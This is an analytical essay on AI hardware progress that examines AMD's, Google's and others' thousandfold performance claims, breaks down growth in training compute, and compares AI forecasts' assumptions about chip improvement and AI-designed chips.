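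A footnote to the press release partly defines the comparison. AMD divided the projected peak performance of a rack of MI500 GPUs by that of an MI300X "platform". A rack is a cabinet of servers, in this case with dozens of GPUs wired together to work as one machine. "Platform" is vaguer, but AMD uses it elsewhere for a set of eight GPUs, about as many as fit in one server. The thousandfold gain is therefore measured from one server with eight GPUs to a full cabinet with dozens.

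### One rack against eight GPUs

This choice makes a large difference for AMD's current rack, Helios, which has 72 MI455X GPUs and a stated peak of 2.9 exaflops in FP4 (AMD, 2026). A post in the AnandTech forum's *CDNA 6 / Instinct MI500 series thread* (2026) puts the MI300X at 1.3 petaflops in FP16, or 10.4 petaflops for eight of them. By the method in AMD's footnote, Helios is already about 280 times as fast as an MI300X platform.

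| Source of the gain | MI300X platform | Helios rack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 8 | 72 | 9x |
| Number format | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4x |
| Peak per GPU, adjusted for the format | 1.3 petaflops | 10 petaflops | 7.7x |

Only the 7.7x is an improvement in the GPU itself. That is still a large gain for less than three years. Nvidia's chips took about five years to improve by a similar amount. AMD has designed a separate GPU, the MI430X, for 64-bit scientific work and plans to ship it in the first half of 2027. This split presumably left more room on the MI455X for circuits that handle short numbers. Some of the gain may also come from extra silicon, because a "GPU" here is a whole package. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils Instinct MI400 Series and CDNA 5 Architecture* (2026) lists 12 dies in the MI455X, eight of them for computing, and 12 stacks of memory.

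The MI500 rack has to be about 3.6 times as fast as Helios to reach a thousandfold gain. AMD has not disclosed how many GPUs the rack will hold or which number formats it compared, so the next table is only an illustration that assumes a move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

| GPUs in the MI500 rack | Gain from more GPUs | Gain from shorter numbers | Gain left per GPU | FP4 peak relative to the MI455X |
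|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9x | 4x | 28x | 3.6x |
| 144 | 18x | 4x | 14x | 1.8x |
| 256 | 32x | 4x | 7.8x | 1.0x |

AMD could keep its promise without making the MI500 any faster than the MI455X if the rack held 256 GPUs, but with 72, each GPU would have to become 3.6 times as fast in about a year. The middle row is a guess from the forum post, with twice as many GPUs as Helios, each 1.75 times as fast.

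The MI300X can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, at twice its 16-bit speed. If AMD measured its gain from that 8-bit peak, the change in number format would contribute only 2x, and the remaining gain needed from each GPU would double in every row. A 72-GPU rack would then need GPUs about seven times as fast as the MI455X, which is hard to believe after one year. A 16-bit baseline, a much bigger rack or both seem more likely.

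A rack also costs far more than a server. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts Helios at $5 million to $5.5 million. AMD estimates that a server with eight of its MI350P cards costs about $327,000. If an MI300X platform cost about the same as that server, Helios would be roughly 16 times as expensive, and its 280-fold gain would be about 17x per dollar, or a little over 4x with the number format held constant. If an MI500 rack cost as much as Helios, the thousandfold gain would be 16x per dollar in the same format.

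Once the MI500 is on sale, a buyer can easily test the claim by dividing the rack's peak 8-bit performance by its number of GPUs and comparing the result with the peak 8-bit performance of one MI300X. The buyer can also compare the two chips' performance per watt and per dollar.

### From peak performance to tokens per second

In its July 2026 keynote slides, AMD raised the promised increase to more than 2,000x in four years, now in "inference throughput". According to TechFinitive's *AMD lays down gauntlet to Nvidia with release of Instinct MI455X* (2026), AMD's chart starts with the MI300X in 2023 and shows tokens per second per GPU on its vertical axis. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and language models produce their answers one token at a time.

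This is a different quantity from the one in January. Dividing by the number of GPUs removes the direct advantage of a bigger rack, so a 2,000-fold gain per GPU is a much stronger claim than a thousandfold gain per rack. But the only MI500 endnote in AMD's slides is still the one from December 2025, which compares the peak of a rack with the peak of a platform. It doesn't give the AI model, number format or conditions behind the new figure.

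AMD disclosed more about another claim from the same event, that the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of the previous year's MI355X (AMD, 2026). According to the footnote, AMD measured both GPUs on the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, in FP4, at low, medium and high "interactivity". The slide shows results of 4x, 15x and 34x.

Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, but it can use each read for many users at once. Serving more users at once raises the GPU's total output but lowers interactivity, because each user waits longer for the next token.

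A company comparing two GPUs can get almost any multiple it likes by choosing a speed per user close to the old GPU's limit. Suppose the old GPU can give a user at most 100 tokens per second and the new one 300. At 20 tokens per second, both can serve large groups of users at once, and the new GPU might produce four times as many tokens in total. At 95, the old GPU can serve very few users at once while the new one can still serve a sizeable group, so the ratio of total tokens might be 30 or more. Just above 100, the old GPU produces nothing at the required speed, so the ratio is infinite.

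AMD's results follow this pattern. In a blog post, AMD gives the 34x figure for high interactivity, so the 4x figure is presumably for low interactivity. The 4x is close to what one would expect from the hardware, since WhatPSU lists up to 4 times the peak arithmetic and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth. AMD also modelled Helios against Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 GPUs. In AMD's model, Helios leads by only 10 to 15%, and the lead changes little with interactivity, probably because neither rack is near its limit.

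The 34x is still an advantage for customers who need fast answers. Some of it may come from the rack, though. A model spread over more GPUs can produce each token sooner, and AMD designed the MI455X for a rack of 72 with fast links between them. The footnote doesn't give the number of GPUs used together in either test.

AMD also claims that the MI455X cuts the cost of a token by up to 18x, based on hourly cloud prices. If the 34x and 18x figures apply to the same conditions, an hour on the newer GPU costs about 1.9 times as much. At low interactivity, customers who process documents overnight, for example, would then get four times the tokens for 1.9 times the price, or about twice as many tokens per dollar.

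The claim of 2,000x covers three such steps, from the MI300X through the MI355X and MI455X to the MI500. Three steps of 4x multiply to 64x, and three steps of 34x to about 39,000x. In the illustration with 144 GPUs per rack, each MI500 would have only 56 times the peak of an MI300X, even with the change of format included. The remaining factor of 36 would have to come from memory, links, software and the choice of interactivity.

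Software can account for part of a claimed thousandfold gain. AMD measured an average gain of 3.3x on three models after it updated the software on the same eight MI355X GPUs. A fair test would therefore use the same model on the MI300X and the MI500, with the best current software for each, and the published results would show throughput across the whole range of interactivity.

### Fifty-five times the performance in one package

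Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and of the network company Arista, explained much more openly where a large gain would come from. The Next Platform (2024) reports that, in a keynote at Hot Interconnects, a conference on computer networks, he projected that a single AI processor package would become 55.4 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. At a constant annual growth rate, that is about 28x in five years.

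Only about 2x of the gain comes from better transistors. Bechtolsheim got this figure by multiplying the 1.5 times higher density and 1.33 times higher speed, at the same power, of TSMC's 2nm process over its 5nm process. Most of the remaining 28x comes from larger packages. He expected a 2028 package to hold more than 60 stacks of memory and cover more than 40 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. If that area is 800 square millimetres, 40 times as much is 32,000 square millimetres, or almost half of a standard wafer. The H100 has one die of about the maximum printable size.

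Heat also rises, from 600 watts per package in 2022 to 4,000 in 2028, or 6.7x. Dividing the 55.4x gain by 6.7 leaves 8.3x per watt in six years, a doubling every two years. Epoch AI found the same pace for leading AI processors, so it isn't extravagant.

However, it is hard to see where the efficiency would come from. The 2x from the process is only a 1.33x gain per watt, although The Next Platform presents it as a gain within the same power budget. The 50% more transistors, each drawing as much power as before, would draw 50% more in total. If the computing silicon grew 28-fold and its power only 6.7-fold, each square millimetre would have about a quarter of the power it had in 2022 and would need to do twice the work. Better architecture and shorter distances between chips would have to improve efficiency by a further factor of about six.

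Communication with other packages grows only 8x, so each package could do about seven times as much arithmetic for every bit it exchanges with the rest of the machine. A program that spends much of its time waiting for other packages would gain far less than 55x.

The article's projection rises to 65x with a later manufacturing process, and to about 100x with better liquid cooling. The article also describes a hypothetical GPU with these gains, but the listed rates, such as 345 teraflops in FP64, are only about ten times those of the H100. A reader commenting below the article more cautiously estimates that performance doubles every two years and power every four, which would put a 64-fold gain around 2036 instead of 2028.

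Progress so far is between the two estimates. Adjusted for number format, Nvidia's Rubin has about nine times the H100's peak training performance. Steady growth towards 55x would have required about 15x by 2026, while the reader's estimate would have required only 4x. In 2028, a package on Bechtolsheim's path would need a 16-bit peak of about 55 petaflops at 4,000 watts. Comparing its performance per square millimetre of silicon with the H100's would show how much of the gain came from better chips.

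### AMD's forecast of ten yottaflops

AMD also forecast in its January press release that the world's computing capacity would rise from 100 zettaflops to more than 10 yottaflops (10,000 zettaflops) in five years. A hundredfold increase over that period means a doubling every nine months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years.

AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) reaches a larger multiple by starting earlier. It puts world AI capacity at about one zettaflop in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and its illustration shows a "10,000x increase in AI compute". The text attributes this growth to demand rather than better chips. It makes the figure look more impressive by equating yottascale computing with millions of Frontier supercomputers, although Frontier qualified as the first exascale machine in 64-bit arithmetic.

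AMD's forecast of a hundredfold increase in five years is slower than recent growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips doubles every seven months, which would give 380x over the same period. If the peak performance of a typical chip rises 4.5x, in line with Epoch AI's trend, a hundredfold increase in the total needs about 22 times as many chips. If AMD's starting figure is in 16-bit arithmetic and its final figure is in 4-bit, the change of format accounts for another 4x, and the number of chips has to grow less than sixfold. AMD doesn't name a format for either figure.

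The forecast can be checked against the electricity it would require. Nvidia's B200 does about 10 trillion FP4 operations per second per watt, so enough B200s to reach 10 yottaflops would draw 1,000 gigawatts. Chips five times as efficient would still need 200 gigawatts, the output of some 200 large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling. The same capacity in 16-bit arithmetic would need more than four times as much power. The forecast is therefore mainly about how many chips and power stations companies will pay for. Testing it means multiplying the number of chips in use by their peak speed in one fixed number format.

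### Google's thousandfold at the same cost

Google's target is harder to reach because the company can't meet it simply by buying more hardware. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told employees on 6 November 2025 that the company had to double its AI serving capacity every six months. Fortune (2025) quotes his aim as "the next 1000x in four to five years" and describes serving capacity as the ability to keep Google's AI products working for their users. Fortune's report relies on the broadcaster CNBC, which saw his slides.

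Doubling every six months would produce a thousandfold increase in five years, while reaching it in four would require doubling about every five months. Vahdat was also describing what Google needs to meet demand, which is weaker evidence than an engineering plan.

According to TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months*, he wanted all this at the same cost and power consumption. The Decoder gives a looser condition, not much more money or energy, and lists the means: more efficient AI models, new chips and closer joint design of hardware and software. With spending and power both fixed, the thousandfold increase would have to come from greater efficiency rather than more data centres.

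Chips would supply only a small part of a thousandfold gain. If Epoch AI's trend continues, chip performance per dollar will rise about 5.2x in five years, which leaves a factor of about 190 to come from shorter number formats, software and better models. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and may beat the trend, but even a 20-fold gain from chips would leave a factor of 50 to come from those other sources.

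Models can improve quickly. One of AMD's July slides compares two models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS, from August 2025, has 120 billion parameters, or weights, and scores 80.1. Qwen 3.5, from March 2026, scores 81.7 with 9 billion, about a thirteenth as many. The saving in arithmetic is much smaller, if there is any, because GPT-OSS uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. A single test is also weak evidence of how well a small model can replace a large one in other work.

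Whether such gains count depends on what Google means by capacity. If Google counts answers of a fixed quality, a smaller model that does the same job raises capacity directly. If it counts tokens from its best model, which may get larger, the improvement could be far smaller.

There are signs that Google will not hold its spending constant. Slashdot's *Google Must Double AI Serving Capacity Every 6 Months To Meet Demand* cites CNBC's report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to $91–93 billion, with a "significant increase" to follow in 2026. SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release* adds that Vahdat did not want to "outspend" competitors, which is a much looser limit than constant spending. Not all of Alphabet's capital spending goes to serving AI, but a budget growing this fast makes it easier to reach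 a thousandfold increase in capacity without a matching gain in efficiency.

For example, four times the hardware, a fivefold gain from chips and a 50-fold gain from models and software would together give a thousandfold increase. To show that it had met the stricter target, Google would have to choose a set of tasks and a quality standard now, and publish the cost and energy per completed task each year until 2030.

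## How much hardware progress do AI forecasts assume?

AI forecasts generally assume that chips keep improving at about the usual pace, without a breakthrough, and that companies also buy more of them and run them for longer. Together, these trends did increase training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, a thousandfold in five years.

### Training compute as a product

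Training compute can be written as a product of four factors:

training compute = spending on hardware × operations per second per dollar × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak performance that the training program achieves. Only the second factor, operations per second per dollar, measures hardware progress.

The largest AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, serves as an example. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion and give its peak as 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, which is about 29 billion per dollar. If xAI used the whole machine for 100 days (8.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, it could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁶ operations:

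7 billion × 29 billion × 8.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because spending has increased. Growth of 4x a year compounds to about 1,000x in five years, and growth of 5x a year to about 3,000x.

The growth rate in Koduri's keynote, a doubling every 3.4 months, would amount to about 200,000x in five years. The data behind that rate ended with AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI leaves out of its trend along with AlphaGo Master. Both are game-playing systems that used most of their computation to simulate games, and including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. The demand that Koduri wanted chips to meet was real, but ending the data at an outlier made its growth look faster.

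### Where the thousandfold came from

Epoch AI has broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 for the models that use the most. Its breakdown uses the number of chips and their speed instead of dollars spent and operations per dollar.

| Factor | Growth per year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 14x |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 8.4x |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 5.6x |
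| Utilisation | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| Product of the four | 4.0x | 1,040x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 1,260x |

The product falls a little short of the direct measurement because developers don't publish every figure for every model. The utilisation trend is based on only 22 models, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its main breakdown. Of the other three factors, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without any improvement in chip speed, training compute would still have grown about 230-fold in five years.

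Part of the 5.6x for chip speed also came from larger chips and higher power.

Longer training runs contributed more than faster chips, but runs can't keep getting longer for much more time. Beyond a certain length, a company does better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects the largest language models to reach it around 2027, with a possible range of 2025 to 2029. It estimates that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If that growth stopped and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow about 3x a year, or 240x in five years, instead of 4.2x a year. To make up the difference with more chips, companies would have to increase the number per run by about 2.4x a year instead of 1.7x.

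At the moment, AI companies have the money to try. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, after $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Some of this spending goes to research and serving customers rather than training. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its trend rate of 1.39x a year (5.2x in five years), roughly four fifths of the growth in Anthropic's computing power would come from higher spending.

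### Growth of the largest AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5x | 98x |
| Power | 2.0x | 32x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 25x |
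| Number of chips | 1.6x | 10x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 10x |

Dividing 98 by 32 gives an improvement in energy efficiency of about 3x in five years. Pilz and colleagues fit a trend to efficiency directly and get 1.34x a year, or 4.3x over the same period. The two results differ because of rounding and errors in each trend. Performance per dollar improves about 3.9x. All of these figures are close to the trends for single chips, as expected, since the efficiency gains came almost entirely from newer chips.

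The performance of these machines grew more slowly than training compute, for three reasons. The 2.5x figure includes government machines, whose performance grew only 1.9x a year, compared with 2.7x for company machines. Measuring each company machine in its fastest number format raises the company rate to 3.0x, because many newer chips can use 8-bit numbers. The length of training runs also grew 1.4x a year, which brings the total to 4.2x (3.0 × 1.4), in line with the measured growth in training compute.

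Throughout the period, companies' largest machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. At any point, a developer could therefore have trained a model with several times more compute by giving one run a larger share of the machine, without a new chip or a new building.

The leading machines of 2019 and 2025 show even less improvement in chips. Colossus is 57 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, but it has 7 times as many chips, draws 23 times as much power and cost 35 times as much. Performance therefore rose 2.5x per watt and only 1.6x per dollar in about six years. The per-dollar figure is probably too low, because governments often get large discounts. The cost estimates can also be wrong by a factor of three.

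If the trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10²² operations per second, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That is 100 times the performance of Colossus for about 30 times the power and cost, so the extrapolation assumes a little more than a threefold gain in performance per watt and per dollar. Without that gain, an equally fast machine would draw 30 gigawatts and cost $700 billion. With a thousandfold gain in performance per watt, it would draw 30 megawatts, a tenth of the power Colossus needed.

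Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, because no industrial site uses anything close to 9 gigawatts. They think companies will respond by spreading training runs over several sites. So far, growth has been faster than they projected. Their trend gives the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026, and Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 in late May. Companies have also announced sites that would keep up with the projection until 2028.

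The recent surge again comes mainly from larger data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The difference implies that efficiency has improved by about 1.4x a year, only slightly faster than before.

### The hardware rates in well-known forecasts

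The best-known early forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI would need. She then projected when someone could afford it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that she treated better algorithms as an equivalent increase in training compute, called effective compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

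A forecast for 2050 depends much more on whether chip progress lasts than a forecast for 2030 does. Spending can multiply quickly for a while, but if the cost of the leading machine kept growing 1.9x a year after 2030, it would roughly equal the annual output of the world economy by about 2040. Further growth would then have to come from better chips and software. At 1.35x a year, chips would improve about 8,000-fold between 2020 and 2050. At half that exponential rate, or about 1.16x a year, they would improve only 90-fold.

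Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published, makes the same division explicit:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. In Davidson's model, the rate of hardware progress isn't fixed in advance but depends on how much research people and AI systems do. AI can therefore speed up chip development, but with diminishing returns, because each improvement takes more research than the last.

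*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share of it will also grow. The forecast underlies *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

| Factor in Dean's forecast | Growth per year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 1.35x | 2.5x |
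| Chip production | 1.65x | 4.5x |
| Leading company's share of the total | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Computing power of the leading company | 3.4x | about 40x |

The 1.35x a year is Epoch AI's historical trend, so even a forecast known for its fast timelines assumes only ordinary progress in chips, or 4.5x over five years. Dean also separates gains in efficiency from gains due to larger chips. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but attributed a factor of 2.4 to more silicon and 2.5 to efficiency.

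Dean's total for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the total had passed 15 million, measured in 8-bit operations. Since then, growth has been at least as fast as he forecast. He forecast that yearly production would rise 2.3x in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

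Dean is less optimistic about the years after 2027. Until then, AI chips can take a growing share of TSMC's advanced wafers, from at most 3% in 2023 to perhaps 40%. After that, production can grow only about as fast as factory capacity, and Dean expects its growth to fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year. If chip efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the world's supply of new computing power would then grow about 1.7x a year, or 14x in five years, compared with 58x at the earlier pace.

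Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the existing trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy can all continue to 2030. It describes a change in society's attitude to AI, for example among investors, as a more credible reason for a slowdown than a technical limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projections to 2031 but draws heavily on Dean's numbers, so it adds little independent support for them.

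Slower growth in compute would also slow progress in AI capabilities, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). The paper models the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, because finding better algorithms also requires compute for experiments. If improvements in chip speed accounted for 27% of compute growth and then stopped, the time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every six. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up software research without more compute; if it could, chips would matter even less.

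### The case for optimism in 2021

Forecasters were already debating how far chips would carry AI in late 2021, and their predictions can now be compared with the results. Optimists started from the industry's roadmap, which projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028 and that stacked layers would take over after that. Past predictions of the end of Moore's law had repeatedly been wrong, so a new one needed unusually good evidence. If AI performance grew in proportion to transistor density multiplied by clock speed, the roadmap alone implied several more years of steady gains.

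The optimists also expected a new kind of memory to replace DRAM, probably within the decade. Above all, they argued that budgets would limit the size of AI systems long before physics did. One of their examples was a machine of 100,000 wafer-sized processors, which would have needed about as much power as the largest solar plants of the time produced.

Critics objected that energy already limited processors, so denser or stacked transistors would mostly add dark silicon and heat. One critic put a 65% chance on a tenfold improvement in operations per joule by 2028 and 10% on a hundredfold improvement. For the tenfold gain, he expected about 2x from manufacturing and 5x from better circuits for short number formats.

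The optimists had two good replies. First, chips run well past their most efficient speed, so a designer with more transistors can run them all a little slower and get more work from the same power. Second, electricity cost less than the hardware, which is still true of the H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 at its full 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price in 2023.

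The critic's efficiency forecast has held up well. From Nvidia's A100 to the B200, performance per watt rose 11x with the switch to FP4 and only 2.8x without it. The tenfold improvement therefore arrived early, and most of it came from short number formats, as he had predicted. A hundredfold improvement by 2028 would require a further ninefold gain.

The optimists were right that companies would spend the money, and the power of the leading machines doubled every year as a result. The optimists were also right that density would keep rising, although it rose more slowly than Moore's law predicted. The best AI chips still use stacks of DRAM, which has no successor yet.

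### What an extra hundredfold would be worth

Suppose chips had improved a hundred times more than they did, with everything else unchanged. AI developers would then have a hundred times more training compute. They would have got there anyway, but later, and the delay depends on how fast training compute grows:

years gained = log(extra gain) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 5x a year, an extra hundredfold is worth log(100) ÷ log(5), or about 2.9 years. The table gives the result for other cases.

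| Extra gain from chips | At 5x a year | At 4x a year | At 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 100x | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 190x | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |

The last row shows the headline version of Intel's claim, a thousandfold gain per dollar in five years, which is about 190 times the gain expected from the trend. If chips had improved that much by 2025, the largest training runs that year would have used as much compute as is now projected for 2028 or 2029. That would have been a very large change, moving AI forward by three or four years.

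This calculation assumes constant spending, which is doubtful. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, companies might spend less because they already had enough, or more because many new uses became profitable. If the gain applied per watt as well as per dollar, power would also stop being a constraint. An extra hundredfold gain could then be worth more than the table suggests, because without it companies would have to wait for new power stations.

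A hundredfold breakthrough in chips would save three years of growth during an investment boom, but far more once spending stops growing. If chips alone drove growth at 1.35x a year, a hundredfold increase would otherwise take about 15 years.

### Could AI-designed chips raise the rate?

AI already helps to design chips. In 2021, Google reported that it had used machine learning to arrange the blocks of circuits on its next generation of AI processors. Arranging them by hand or with ordinary software is slow because moving one block changes the best position for many others. A single run of the software can take a week, after which engineers adjust the design and run it again. Faster tools shorten this process and free people for other work, in companies where hundreds may work on layout alone.

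The strongest argument for a large effect is that specialised chips have brought large gains before. Graphics processors ran AI programs perhaps 5 to 10 times as fast as general processors, and Google's first TPUs ran them 15 to 30 times as fast as the hardware they replaced. A company normally needs a year or two to design a new chip, and by then AI developers may have moved on to a different kind of model. If AI could produce a finished design in weeks, each new kind of model could have its own chip almost at once.

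But most of that gain came from devoting more of the chip to useful arithmetic, and that share can't exceed 100%. Today's AI processors are already specialised, so the next gain is likely to be smaller. Better layout is limited too, because it shortens wires but doesn't change the transistors. Someone must also verify that a new design works before a factory makes it, and this is harder to automate because a mistake in the finished chip is so expensive.

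Manufacturing is slower still. Even if AI halved the five to seven years that TSMC needs to bring a new process to high volume, a process begun in 2027 would not reach high volume until around 2030. AI can propose new materials and plan better experiments, but engineers still have to send test wafers through hundreds of steps, and chipmakers have to build and equip new factories. Dean estimates that the capacity of TSMC's most advanced lines grows by only about 15% a year.

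In the scenario behind Dean's forecast, the leading company has about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Even so, using AI to design chips raises the efficiency of the average chip made that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a gain of 9%. Dean expects a small gain because further improvements are getting harder and the company would use most of its AI researchers for other work. Most of the gain comes from chips specialised for running models rather than training them.

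The nine percent forecast covers a single year, and the effect could grow later. If AI doubled the exponential rate of chip progress, from 1.35x to 1.82x a year, chips would improve 20x over five years instead of 4.5x. With training compute growing 5x a year, the extra gain would equal about eleven months of that growth. To reach a thousandfold in five years, AI would have to multiply the exponential rate of chip progress by 4.6, starting immediately, although the manufacturing processes for most of those five years are already in development.

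AI-designed chips would help more after 2027 if wafers become as scarce as Dean expects, because a better design gets more computing power from the same wafer without needing a new factory. If production grew 1.25x a year and AI raised the growth in chip efficiency to 1.82x a year, the supply of new computing power would grow about 2.3x a year, roughly the pace Dean forecasts until 2027. On these assumptions, using AI to design chips would prolong the current growth without speeding it up.
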